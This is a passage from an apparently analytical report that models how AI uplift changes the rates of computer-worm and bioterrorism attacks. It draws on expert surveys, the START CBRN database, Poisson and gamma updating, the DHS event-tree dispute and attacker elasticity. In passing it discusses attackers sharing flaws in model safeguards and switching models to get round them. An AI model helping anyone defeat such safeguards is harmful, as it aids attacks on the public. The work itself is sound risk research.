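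Suppose, hypothetically, that the chance of being capable is zero for hobbyists, 1% for professionals, 10% for teams of ten, 50% for states with strong cyber forces and 100% for the most capable states. With Halstead and Righetti's estimates of willingness, the annual probability of a worm is then 6%. If AI raises the professionals' capability from 1% to 25%, the annual probability of a worm rises to 25%, about four times as high. If the willingness of teams of ten is the superforecasters' 90% instead of 4%, the probability is 14% without AI and 32% with it, a little more than double. The disagreement changes the ratio a lot, but AI adds 18 or 19 percentage points in either case.

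This calculation treats 25% as the probability that every professional becomes capable. The risk is higher if 25% is instead the share of professionals who become capable. Under a Poisson model, an 85% chance that at least one professional is willing corresponds to an average of 1.9 willing professionals. An average of 0.47 would then be both willing and capable, and the chance of at least one would be 38%, compared with 21% from multiplying 85% by 25%. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers in each class might have been better.

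### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti partnered with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask experts and superforecasters about a hypothetical study in which AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. Respondents assumed that anyone could download the AI systems and that there were no safeguards. They estimated the risk for 2026 in this scenario and in a baseline scenario with no further improvements in AI.

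The median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all data-damaging worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Separately, Halstead and Righetti's risk model, which covers only the first major worm, gave an increase of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The survey was a pilot with 21 respondents in its first wave, eight of them experts, and 17 in its second. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on earlier drafts of the report. With so few respondents, one or two different answers could have moved a median considerably.

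The number of extra worms depends on the starting level. One worm as damaging as NotPetya in the 26 years from 1998 to 2023 suggests an annual probability of about 4%. Tripling this would give 12%, or one such worm every eight or nine years instead of every 26. The survey results imply that baseline damage was already in the billions of dollars a year. For example, if damage is $20 billion a year after a fivefold rise, it was $4 billion a year before.

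These damage estimates are much higher than the historical record alone would suggest. A 12% annual chance of a $10 billion worm gives an expected loss of only $1.2 billion a year. Respondents must have had much more frequent or much larger worms in mind to expect tens of billions.

Halstead and Righetti collected the answers between July 2025 and January 2026, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that is far better at developing exploits than earlier models. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the hypothetical study in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative. They don't think AI has reached that level yet, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was publicly available when they wrote, but they can't easily rule out that such a version would reach it.

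The added risk might not last a whole year. AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, but users take time to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect risk to rise in the first two weeks to three months after the release of a more capable model, and consider the long-term effect ambiguous. If a release triples the rate for three months and the rate then returns to its old level, the expected number of events that year rises by only 50%.

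### Why the largest worms dominate expected damage

WannaCry contained an accidental off switch, which stopped the attack after seven hours. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it spread much further. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of these worms could each have caused about $100 billion of damage. For a future worm, they use a damage range of $10 billion to $150 billion and base the upper end on scenarios from the insurance market Lloyd's.

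When damage varies this much, most of the expected total can come from events that almost never happen. Suppose worms come in three sizes, with these hypothetical frequencies:

| Damage per worm | Frequency | Expected damage per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | once in 10 years | $0.10 billion | 7% |
| $10 billion | once in 30 years | $0.33 billion | 23% |
| $100 billion | once in 100 years | $1.00 billion | 70% |

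The largest worms make up 7% of the events but cause 70% of the expected damage, because worms that do ten times as much damage are still about a third as frequent. If they were less than a tenth as frequent, the smallest worms would cause the most expected damage.

There is a 90% chance that a decade passes without a $100 billion worm. Damage in such a decade would average $0.43 billion a year, less than a third of the long-run average of $1.43 billion. A company that estimated the average from recent losses would therefore usually underestimate it. In the ransomware example, by contrast, 128 attacks a year soon provide enough data to estimate the average loss, unless ransomware also causes a few enormous losses.

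Expert estimates have a similar weakness. Murray and colleagues asked for best guesses and plausible ranges, but they acknowledge that people find it hard to judge the probability and size of extreme losses intuitively. They suggest modelling these losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount. For worms, the probability of $10 billion or more in damage in a year is useful, but it doesn't distinguish a $10 billion worm from a $100 billion one.

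### Multiplying factors or asking for the total

A sceptic could object that multiplying so many uncertain numbers is less informative than asking experts directly for the total. Small errors do accumulate. Ten stages that each succeed 76% of the time have a combined success rate of 6.4%, as in the ransomware example. If an expert instead estimates 68% for each stage, the result is 2.1%. Experts could easily make this mistake if they forget that each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages.

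A product also leaves out any route to harm that the analyst didn't think of. Halstead and Righetti's reviewers suggested that a worm might spread widely by combining several weaker exploits, or by rewriting its own code to avoid defences. The risk model leaves out both routes, but someone who estimates the total directly can allow for them.

Halstead and Righetti accept much of this criticism. They cite evidence that splitting an estimate into parts sometimes improves accuracy, but also that simple models usually forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce. Each added parameter requires another choice by the analyst that others can't easily check. They therefore kept their model small and also asked for direct estimates.

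The best reply to the objection is that people who agree on a total may need to revise it very differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose one expert thinks that criminal groups are 90% likely to be willing to release a worm but only 5% likely to be capable, and another thinks they are 5% likely to be willing and 90% likely to be capable. Both put the annual probability of an attack at 4.5%, so a survey of totals alone would show complete agreement. If a test then shows that AI makes such groups fully capable, the first expert's estimate should rise to 90% and the second's only to 5%.

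The worm survey produced a milder version of this pattern. Halstead and Righetti found broad agreement about the overall size of the risk, but large disagreements about how willing states are and how capable mid-level attackers are. These disagreements make the agreement on the total less reassuring, but they also show which questions further research should address.

Using both methods is therefore better than choosing one, although agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it seems. The same people answered both sets of questions after reading the same 16-page summary, so a mistaken belief they shared about worms would affect both results. An analyst can correct the product for ransomware against recorded payments. A large gap between the product and the direct estimate for worms would show that one of them was wrong, but the record of worms is too short to show which.

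## The record of past attacks: testing a rate on few events

A year of complete payment records could be enough to show that an estimate for ransomware is bad. The record for biological weapons contains no catastrophes, but it does contain many smaller attacks and failed plots. These are enough to rule out very high rates and give some idea of how often people try, but not to determine whether the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% or 1%, Righetti's estimates without and with AI help.

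### What the record counts

Righetti takes the main figures from a database of attempts by non-state actors to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The public can search it through the University of Maryland's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search*.

| Attempts | Recorded | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| By individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
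| Involving biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| By individuals, involving biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

Righetti's "successful" cases are most likely plots that got as far as an attempted attack, whether or not the weapon worked, although Righetti describes them as cases in which someone obtained a weapon. Righetti's numbers closely match those in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a description of the same database written for START, the terrorism research centre that compiles it. Binder reports 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. About 132 events involved biological agents, and 28 of these were attacks or attempts.

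The other events are mostly plots that the police stopped or the plotters abandoned. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, an earlier collection, also included "proto-plots", but Righetti finds only three in the current data and thinks that is too few.

About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons such as ricin that can't spread from person to person. According to Binder, every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin. The 21% success rate for individuals is therefore weak evidence of how often someone trying to make a virus would succeed. Even for future plots similar to the past ones, the rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 34%, because it is based on only ten successes.

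### From counts to attempts per million people

AI may change how many people are capable of an attack, so an analyst needs to know how often capable people try. Righetti starts with the 48 attempts by individuals and keeps the 13 that didn't involve toxins. Where the database records education, at least half of the individuals had been to university, so Righetti multiplies by 0.5. About 21 million people worldwide have a science or engineering degree and enough money to try, and the record covers about 30 years:

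13 × 0.5 / (21 million × 30 years) = 0.01 attempts per million people per year

This is one attempt per 100 million people per year, or about one every five years among the 21 million.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain by almost a factor of two in either direction, since a count of 13 is consistent with a long-run average between 7 and 22. The choice of which cases to count affects the figure more. A separate review of case studies looked for people who would plausibly have tried to cause an epidemic if the technology had allowed it, and found the equivalent of about 2.5 cases with the relevant education between 1970 and 2024. That gives a rate of 0.002 per million per year, about a fifth of the first figure.

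Mistakes in the denominator can be larger still. Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with plots to assassinate the US president, of which there have been 32 since the Second World War. The main text divides these by 400 million person-years and gets about 0.1 per million per year. But 175 million American adults, the average over the period, accumulate 400 million person-years in little more than two years. The rate over the whole period is about 0.0025, which is the figure in the report's own appendix. Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers assumes 0.03 for graduates, which is higher than any of the three corrected figures. That assumption can be right only if many attempts went unrecorded.

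### What thirty quiet years show

If the event rate λ is constant, the probability of 30 years without an event is e^(−30λ). This probability is 5% when λ is about 0.1 a year, so 30 years without an event give a 95% upper bound of about 0.1 events a year. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is roughly three divided by the number of years. Such a record is enough to reject a model that puts the rate without AI at 0.2 a year, since the probability of seeing no events in 30 years would then be only 0.25%.

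Thirty years without an epidemic is 96% likely if the true rate is 0.15% a year and 74% likely if it is 1%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now put 56% on the lower one. Reaching 95% would take about 350 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic next year would be much stronger evidence, favouring the higher rate by nearly seven to one.

Nearly all of those years came before AI systems could help much, so they limit the rate without AI, whereas the 1% applies to a world with it. For a newly released model, the record starts at its release, and one year without an event gives an upper bound of three events a year.

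### Updating a rate with a gamma prior

Analysts rarely choose between just two rates. A more flexible approach is to describe beliefs about λ with a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(s−1) × e^(−Tλ) and whose mean is s/T. If m events then occur in t years, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to λ^m × e^(−λt). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(s+m−1) × e^(−(T+t)λ)

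This is another gamma distribution, with s + m in place of s and T + t in place of T. The prior therefore has the same effect as having already seen s events in T years, and the new estimate of the rate is (s + m)/(T + t).

Suppose an analyst's prior for catastrophes has s = 1 and T = 100, which gives a mean of 1% a year. Attempts are more common, so their prior has s = 1 and T = 2. Both priors are invented, but the 13 attempts come from Righetti's count.

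| Thirty-year record | Updated mean per year | 90% credible interval | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophes | 0.0077 | 0.0004 to 0.023 | 58 |
| One catastrophe | 0.015 | 0.003 to 0.036 | 13 |
| 13 attempts | 0.44 | 0.26 to 0.65 | 2.4 |

Before the thirty years without an event, the interval for catastrophes ran from 0.0005 to 0.030, also a factor of 58. Those years lowered every value by 23% but did not reduce the ratio between the ends of the interval. In this model, only events can reduce that ratio, because only events increase s.

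Attempts are common enough to narrow the range for the attempt rate, but counting them doesn't necessarily improve the estimate of λ. Suppose 40 attempts in 30 years all failed. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is then 7.2%, and multiplying it by 1.33 attempts a year gives 0.096 events per year. Thirty years without a successful attack give nearly the same bound, even if we don't know the number of attempts.

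The number of attempts is useful when there is separate evidence about how often they succeed, such as a laboratory trial, or when the aim is to detect a change. If AI doubled attempts from 1.33 to 2.67 a year, the record after ten years would contain about 27 instead of 13, a difference of more than three standard deviations. If it doubled the rate of epidemics from 0.15% to 0.3% a year, we would expect 0.03 epidemics in ten years instead of 0.015, which is too small a difference to detect.

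Failures also show at which stage attempts end. Help in the laboratory could raise the rate a lot if most plotters never manage to produce the agent, but it would matter less if the police stop most of them afterwards. Binder suggests for a similar reason that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' capabilities than successful attacks do. Plotters who give up on one weapon sometimes turn to another. START knows of 32 plots that the plotters abandoned, and 12 of those led to a plot with conventional weapons.

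Records of past attacks often lack details. START's companion database of individual actors does not record the education of 393 of its 541 people, which makes it hard to say how many attempts came from novices.

### Attempts missing from the record

Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of attempts is over 10 a year, more than 30 times as many. Their estimate is hard to check, but there are good reasons to expect a gap. US state and local authorities don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop, and the police may prefer to keep some cases quiet.

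START uses only public sources and keeps most purely criminal cases in a separate database. Binder's percentages for that database imply about 20 ricin events worldwide, mostly between 2014 and 2023, or roughly two a year. A broader definition can therefore give a figure much higher than 0.3 even from public records, though this doesn't show that the experts' figure is right.

Whether missing attempts distort λ depends on where the success rate comes from. Suppose a database lists 10 attempts in 30 years, one of them successful, but there were really 300 attempts and the other 290 all failed.

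- **Success rate from the same record:** The database gives 10/30 attempts a year and a success rate of 1/10, so λ is 0.033. The true figures are 300/30 and 1/300, which also give 0.033. The missing attempts cancel out.
- **Success rate from a laboratory trial:** If the trial finds 5%, and we ignore other obstacles, the recorded attempts give a λ of 0.017 and the true number gives 0.5. The whole thirtyfold error carries over.

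The first calculation is valid only if the database contains every successful attack. An epidemic would be hard to miss, but investigators might not realise it was deliberate. A small poisoning could easily escape notice.

The cancellation also fails if AI adds percentage points to the success rate instead of multiplying it. Adding 10 points doubles λ when starting from the recorded success rate of 10%, but makes λ 31 times as high when starting from the true rate of 0.33%.

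However, many of the missing attempts probably involved far less work than the trial did, so multiplying the recorded attempts by 30 without also adjusting the trial's 5% would be a mistake.

### When attacks come in waves

START's database records an average of 17 events a year from 1990 to 2024. A Poisson model with that rate gives a 5% chance of ten or fewer events in a year, yet every year since 2017 has had ten or fewer. Some reports arrive late, and part of the pattern is a long decline since about 2000, but attacks also came in waves. Binder traces these waves to the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. In 1998, China attributed 22 events to one group. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency.

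Imitation can have a similar effect. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and that people inspired by a group but not connected to it carried out half of them. But COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to Islamic State or al-Qaeda. With AI, attackers could also share a tool or a newly found flaw in a model's safeguards, the case that Clymer and colleagues simulated.

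A common model for clustered counts is the negative binomial distribution. One way to obtain it is to draw a new rate each year from a gamma distribution and then draw the number of events from a Poisson distribution with that rate. If the average rate is λ, the variance of the yearly count is λ + λ²/s, and

probability of no events in a year = (1 + λ/s)^(−s)

The parameter s is called the dispersion here, and smaller values mean more clustering. With λ = 0.2 and a hypothetical s of 0.1, the year's rate is below about 0.001 in half of years but above 1 in about one year in 17.

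| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Average events per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Variance | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| At least one event in a year | 18% | 10% |
| At least two | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| At least three | 0.1% | 2.2% |

For the same average number of attacks, clustering almost halves the annual probability of at least one attack but makes years with three or more about 20 times as common. A government that prepares for one attack at a time would be more exposed under the negative binomial.

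Years without an event are also weaker evidence of a low rate when events cluster, because clustering makes long quiet periods more likely at a given average rate. With s = 0.1, the 95% upper bound from thirty such years rises from 0.10 to 0.17 events per year.

The gamma distribution, used earlier to describe uncertainty about a fixed rate, here describes a rate that changes from year to year. The two interpretations give the same predictions for a single year but different ones for longer periods. With an average of 0.2 events a year and s = 0.1, the chance of a decade without an event is 33% if each year brings a new rate and 74% if the rate is fixed but unknown.

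All these comparisons hold the average at 0.2, but imitation would also raise the average. If each attack inspires an average of 0.5 more attacks, and those inspire others at the same rate, the total is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., or twice the original number.

### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

When the record contains only one very large attack, or none, analysts can try to estimate the rate of such attacks from the sizes of smaller ones. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, did this for the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in New York by the count they used. They estimated the probability of at least one attack that large among the 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007.

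A simplified version of the calculation uses only the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. The share of these that killed at least x people roughly follows a power law, (x/10)^(−1.4). The chance that one of them kills 2,749 or more is then (2,749/10)^(−1.4), or about 1 in 2,600. Multiplying by 994 gives 0.38 expected attacks of that size in 40 years, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

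The full method removes the 2001 attack from the data, fits a distribution to the rest and repeats this on 10,000 random resamples. The estimate depends on the distribution. A log-normal gives 11%, a stretched exponential gives 19%, and two versions of the power law give 30% and 35%. We can't tell from the data which is right, because the distributions differ mainly at sizes where there are hardly any attacks. The estimate also depends on the database. The Global Terrorism Database uses a broader definition that includes a massacre in Rwanda, and with its data the power law gives 53%, with a 90% interval of 12% to 85%.

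Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another such attack between 2012 and 2021:

| Deadly attacks per year | Chance of at least one as large as 9/11 |
|---|---|
| 400 | 4% to 12% |
| 2,000 | 19% to 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% to 94% |

The number of attacks matters more here than the choice of distribution, and it is unstable. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the share of attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at around 8%. Past data may therefore be a better guide to how severe attacks are than to how often they happen.

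The decade seems to have passed without an attack of that size, though this depends on whether wartime massacres count as terrorism. The absence of such an attack hardly tests the forecast, because its probability was 54% to 81% under the middle scenario.

Paddock (2013), in an *Editorial* on the study, reports that other statisticians questioned whether terrorist attacks are independent and follow one unchanging distribution. Mohler (2014), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, cites several "self-exciting" models, in which each attack temporarily makes others more likely. Clauset and Woodard accept that their assumption is not exactly true and that it fails over very long periods, but argue that it is reasonable for attacks worldwide over several decades.

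For chemical and biological attacks alone, they put the chance of at least one as deadly as 9/11 at 2.3% over the 40 years, with a 90% interval from zero to 8.5%. This is about 0.06% a year, not far from Righetti's 0.15% for a lone attacker's epidemic. The similarity is weak confirmation, because the two figures describe different events and the extrapolation rests on very little data. Over the 35 years in START's database, CBRN agents killed at least 546 people, a fifth of the number killed in New York on 9/11. Most of the attacks involved chemicals, and a pathogen that spreads from person to person may kill on a scale that can't be predicted from past poisonings.

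## The US bioterrorism risk assessment: attackers who respond to their chances

Because there were so few biological attacks to count, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked experts how often terrorists would attempt one. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, first issued in 2006, combined their answers with thousands of other estimated probabilities and ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The assessment started a dispute among risk analysts about whether a terrorist's decision to attack can be treated as a random event with a fixed rate. An estimate of uplift from AI also assumes a fixed rate if it raises the chance of success without changing the number of attempts.

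### A rate of attack supplied by experts

DHS used an event tree, a method engineers developed to analyze nuclear reactor accidents. The tree lists the stages of a process in order, and each possible outcome of a stage is a branch with its own probability. For a reactor, one stage might be whether a pump starts. The DHS tree had 17 stages. Terrorists determined the outcomes of 12, such as the choice of target, and the other five were chances for the authorities to intercept or detect the attack. By the chain rule, the probability of a complete path is the product of the probabilities along it.

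The details come from the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review by a committee of the US National Academies. The first stage was the frequency of attack, for which experts judged how likely each of four Poisson rates was. If they had thought 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 attempts a year equally likely, for example, the average would have been about 0.4. Most of the experts worked for Battelle, a research contractor. They also gave a probability and a range for each branch in the later stages, and a computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these ranges. According to the committee, the ranges added nothing to the expected result, which depends only on the averages.

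The published ranking contained no event rate. DHS scaled the results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, and left the scaling factor out of its report. The committee pointed out that better defences could cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds without changing the numbers in the ranking. Those numbers would also stay the same if AI tripled the number of attempts with every agent.

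### Should the number of attempts be an input?

The committee's main objection was that experts had to predict what terrorists would do before anyone had analysed the terrorists' options. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than previously thought, the assessment's estimate of deaths would rise, but its probability of terrorists choosing that agent would stay the same. The committee wanted the probabilities of terrorists' choices to be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters".

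The committee also rejected the fixed rate. After any detected attack, even a failed one, governments change their defences and terrorists change their plans, so the committee thought the Poisson rate would "almost surely" no longer apply. A later stage of the tree, which covered repeated attacks, also assumed that every further attack had the same chance of success. DHS used the wrong formula for the average number of these attacks. If terrorists get away with each further attack 90% of the time, they make ten attacks on average before someone stops them, but the original formula gives 1.25 and a revised one gives 91. The committee recommended deleting both stages and not basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

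This was harsher than the verdict in the National Academies' interim report, which relied on briefings alone and called the method "adequate but incomplete". In its reply, DHS (2008) conceded only one mathematical error, which it said had not affected the results. It argued that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' objectives when giving their probabilities, an idea one committee member had defended at a meeting. DHS also commissioned a poll of risk analysts and a literature review, which found that experts disagreed about event trees for terrorism.

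I think the reply is reasonable for an estimate of today's frequency. An analyst who knows a group well can account for its reasoning and still express the result as one number. But that number reflects the group's chances of success at the time of the estimate. If an AI system then triples those chances, the analyst has to revise the number to estimate uplift, and the event tree provides no way to do that.

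DHS continued the assessment despite the criticism. It said the 2008 edition already included several of the recommendations, and it promised to include others in future updates every two years. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009), in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*, defended the method by pointing to its 30-year record in fields such as industrial safety. In 2010, Ezell, Bennett (who had managed the assessment at DHS) and colleagues published a longer defence, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They multiplied the probability of an attack by its probability of success and its consequences, and saw "no fundamental difference" between judging probabilities for terrorists and for natural or engineered systems.

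### What the attacker knows and the analyst doesn't

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued against that claim with invented examples. Brown had been a member of the National Academies committee. Publishing a forecast doesn't affect an earthquake, but in two of the examples the defender's ranking of likely attacks changes what the attacker does. In one, the attacker reads the ranking and picks an attack from the middle, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. In the other, the attacker has no idea what will work and copies the top of the list, so any ranking would come true, including a random one.

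Their best example doesn't depend on a leaked document. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with 60%. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend all the money defending against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or split the money, cutting deaths from either plan to 200,000. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, splitting the money is better, as the middle column shows. An analyst might instead protect only against B, since it looks better to the attacker.

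| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker always picks B | If the attacker checks B first | If the attacker sees the defences and maximises expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 600,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 300,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 120,000 |

Brown and Cox also say that better-informed attackers can be less of a threat, because they may discover that neither plan would work and give up. If the attacker can check both plans, the chance of an attack falls from 100% to 72%, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because every attack that still happens succeeds. An AI system that helped people judge their own plans accurately could likewise reduce attempts while increasing successful attacks. A government that counted only attempts would then wrongly conclude that the threat had fallen.

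Records of past success can mislead for a related reason, which Brown and Cox illustrate with another set of invented numbers:

| Attackers | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups. Type A's overall success rate, in the bottom row, is four times as high only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. If the government defends against type A and the attackers switch to B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The per-attempt success p therefore depends partly on which attackers choose which method.

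Ezell replied that Brown and Cox had "repackaged" limitations he had already described. They answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had not refuted any of their examples. They argued that asking intelligence analysts to consider what terrorists know may be "worse than useless" if the terrorists know something the analysts don't. Their examples prove that expert probabilities can mislead, but not that they usually do. For evidence, Brown and Cox cite research by Tetlock, which they say found expert forecasts of political actors slightly less useful than random guesses. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and colleagues to support the view that forecasting has shown promise even without a good historical comparison.

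### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Academies committee proposed several replacements for the event tree. In a red-team exercise, people play the terrorists and try to win. In a decision tree, random events stay random, but the terrorist always chooses the option with the highest expected damage. In a defender-attacker-defender model, the government invests in defences, the terrorist observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the government then limits the damage using the defences it bought. The last column of the first table shows the result of applying the first two steps of this model to Brown and Cox's numbers. The government should split its money, because that minimises the damage from the attacker's best option.

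DHS objected that this overestimates how well terrorists can predict the harm from an attack, since even the US government, after a decade of modelling, can't always predict which attack would do the most harm. A realistic model would have to use the consequences terrorists expect, and nobody has data on those. This is a good objection for most past groups, but it becomes weaker if AI systems can help attackers compare their options.

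A more basic limitation is that these models can't produce a yearly number of events once the committee has deleted the frequency stage. Each number in the first table applies only if someone decides to attack and has the means to do it. The models can show where to spend a defence budget, but anyone who needs a rate still has to estimate the number of attempts, and can at most try to make that estimate depend on the chance of success.

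### Attempts that rise with the chance of success

The simplest way to do this is with an elasticity, written ε. If success becomes 1% more likely, the number of attempts rises by about ε percent. For larger changes, attempts are proportional to p^ε. Since the event rate multiplies attempts by p, and if the bottleneck factor b stays the same, then

λ after ÷ λ before = (p after ÷ p before)^(1+ε)

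With ε = 0, this is the fixed-rate model. With ε = 0.5, tripling p multiplies the rate by 3^1.5, or 5.2. In the invented example from the start, where λ was 0.2 events per year, the rate would rise to 1.04 instead of 0.6, an uplift of 0.84 events per year instead of 0.4.

| ε | Rate if p rises by 10% | Rate if p triples | Rate if p falls by two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | × 1.05 | × 1.7 | × 0.58 |
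| 0 | × 1.10 | × 3.0 | × 0.33 |
| 0.3 | × 1.13 | × 4.2 | × 0.24 |
| 0.5 | × 1.15 | × 5.2 | × 0.19 |
| 1 | × 1.21 | × 9.0 | × 0.11 |

The last column shows that a positive elasticity also makes safeguards more valuable, because they discourage some attempts as well as causing others to fail.

Righetti's scenario for lone attackers implies an elasticity. Science and engineering graduates become twice as likely to try as their laboratory success rises from 1% to 11%, so ε = ln 2 / ln 11, or about 0.3. Together, the two changes multiply this group's rate by 22 instead of 11. Righetti assumes that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, whose success only doubles, are no more likely to try than before, so their ε is zero. These are judgements, and nobody has measured ε for this kind of attack.

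Some evidence suggests that the number of attempts isn't fixed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* cites a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that groups attack more often as they grow and gain experience. Attacks also help a group grow. The two states behind the major computer worms of 2017 acted within three months of the leak that made such worms much easier to build. But the study measures the effect of size and experience rather than of better odds of success, and neither case is much evidence about individuals working alone.

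ε may also not be constant. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. Suppose that 50 actors will try whatever their chances are and that another 100 will try only if p is at least 0.02. Each actor makes two attempts a year, and b is 0.2. If AI raises p from 0.01 to 0.019, nobody new joins and the fixed-rate model is right. If p instead rises to 0.03, all 100 join and the rate goes from 0.2 to 1.8, nine times as high. Tripling p again, to 0.09, only triples the rate, because all 150 actors are already trying. In general, if F(p) is the number of actors whose minimum is p or lower, the elasticity at p is p × F′(p) / F(p), so an analyst shouldn't apply an elasticity from one range of p to another.

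Attackers respond to how likely they think they are to succeed, which may differ from their real chance. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected novices with AI to succeed five times as often as they actually did, and would-be attackers could easily make the same mistake. If they believe AI has tripled their chances when it hasn't changed them, attempts, and therefore λ, still rise by 73% at an elasticity of 0.5. A real improvement doesn't attract more attackers until people hear about it.

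### Attackers who wait, give up or go elsewhere

A higher chance of success can lead to fewer attempts. A group that wants only one success can stop sooner if its attacks work more often. Attackers who expect next year's AI systems to be more helpful may also postpone an attempt, in which case a year with few attempts would be weak evidence about later years. Effects like these can make ε negative, but the rate of successful attacks still rises with p as long as ε is above −1.

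Many attackers would also choose a simpler weapon. Suppose a conventional attack succeeds 40% of the time. If p for a biological attack rises from 1% to 3%, the conventional attack is still far more likely to work, so a group that mainly wants to succeed has no reason to switch. If ten groups switched anyway and made one attempt each, there would be, on average, four fewer successful conventional attacks and, with b = 0.2, only 0.06 more successful biological ones. Total harm would rise only if a successful biological attack did at least 67 times as much damage as a conventional one. It might well do that much, but an estimate that counts only the new biological attacks leaves out the conventional attacks they replaced.

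Unlike a hurricane, an attacker can be deterred by information about defences. Brown and Cox suggest that a government could prevent some attacks by revealing credible information about its countermeasures. An AI company that publicises its monitoring might likewise deter some people. Publishing the tasks on which a model helps most could have the opposite effect, as in the example where the attacker copies the top of the defender's list.

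People who don't give up may move to another AI model. In the example with 100 attempts a year and b = 0.2, an unprotected model raises p from 0.01 to 0.03 and adds 0.4 events per year. Suppose its developer adds safeguards that remove all of this help, but 80% of the actors switch to a competitor's model that gives them a p of 0.025. The average p is then 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.022. The rate falls from 0.6 to 0.44 events per year, so the safeguards prevent 0.16 events per year instead of 0.4. The developer would see 80% of its malicious users disappear and might conclude that it had prevented 80% of the added harm, but it would have prevented only 40%.

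### When a fixed rate is good enough

Ignoring the elasticity makes the estimated rate wrong by a factor of r^ε, where r is the factor by which the chance of success changes. With ε = 0.5, the error is 5% if the chance of success rises by 10%, which hardly matters, and 73% if it triples. The chance of success would have to rise 81-fold for the error to reach a factor of nine, which was the overall uncertainty when each of the four factors in the rate equation was uncertain by a factor of three.

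That comparison overstates how well the fixed-rate model measures uplift. If an analyst overestimates the number of actors or b by the same factor with and without AI, dividing one rate by the other cancels the error, but an error in ε remains because it is an error about how the two cases differ. A fixed rate may therefore be adequate for estimating how many events to expect next year and still give a poor estimate of how much AI has changed that number.

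It works best over short periods, before attackers have learned about a new system, and for actors whose numbers don't depend on their chances of success, such as a state agency with a fixed staff. It works worst when a widely publicised model makes a previously hopeless attack feasible for many people.

Measuring ε would require counts of attempts before and after attackers learned that their odds had changed. An AI company's records of blocked requests can't provide these counts by themselves, since someone who moves to another model no longer appears in them and someone who opens five accounts may appear five times. An analyst without such counts should calculate the rate for several values of ε, including a negative one. If p triples, the rate increases by a factor of 1.7 when ε is −0.5 and 5.2 when ε is 0.5.

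## Which factor matters most: the cases compared

The published models all multiply numbers of people or attempts by chances of success, but they count different things. An attempt means an attack on one company's network in one model and at least a month of laboratory work in another, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

| Model | Unit of effort | Source of actor numbers | Obstacles outside the success rate | How events arise | Output | Check against data |
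|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
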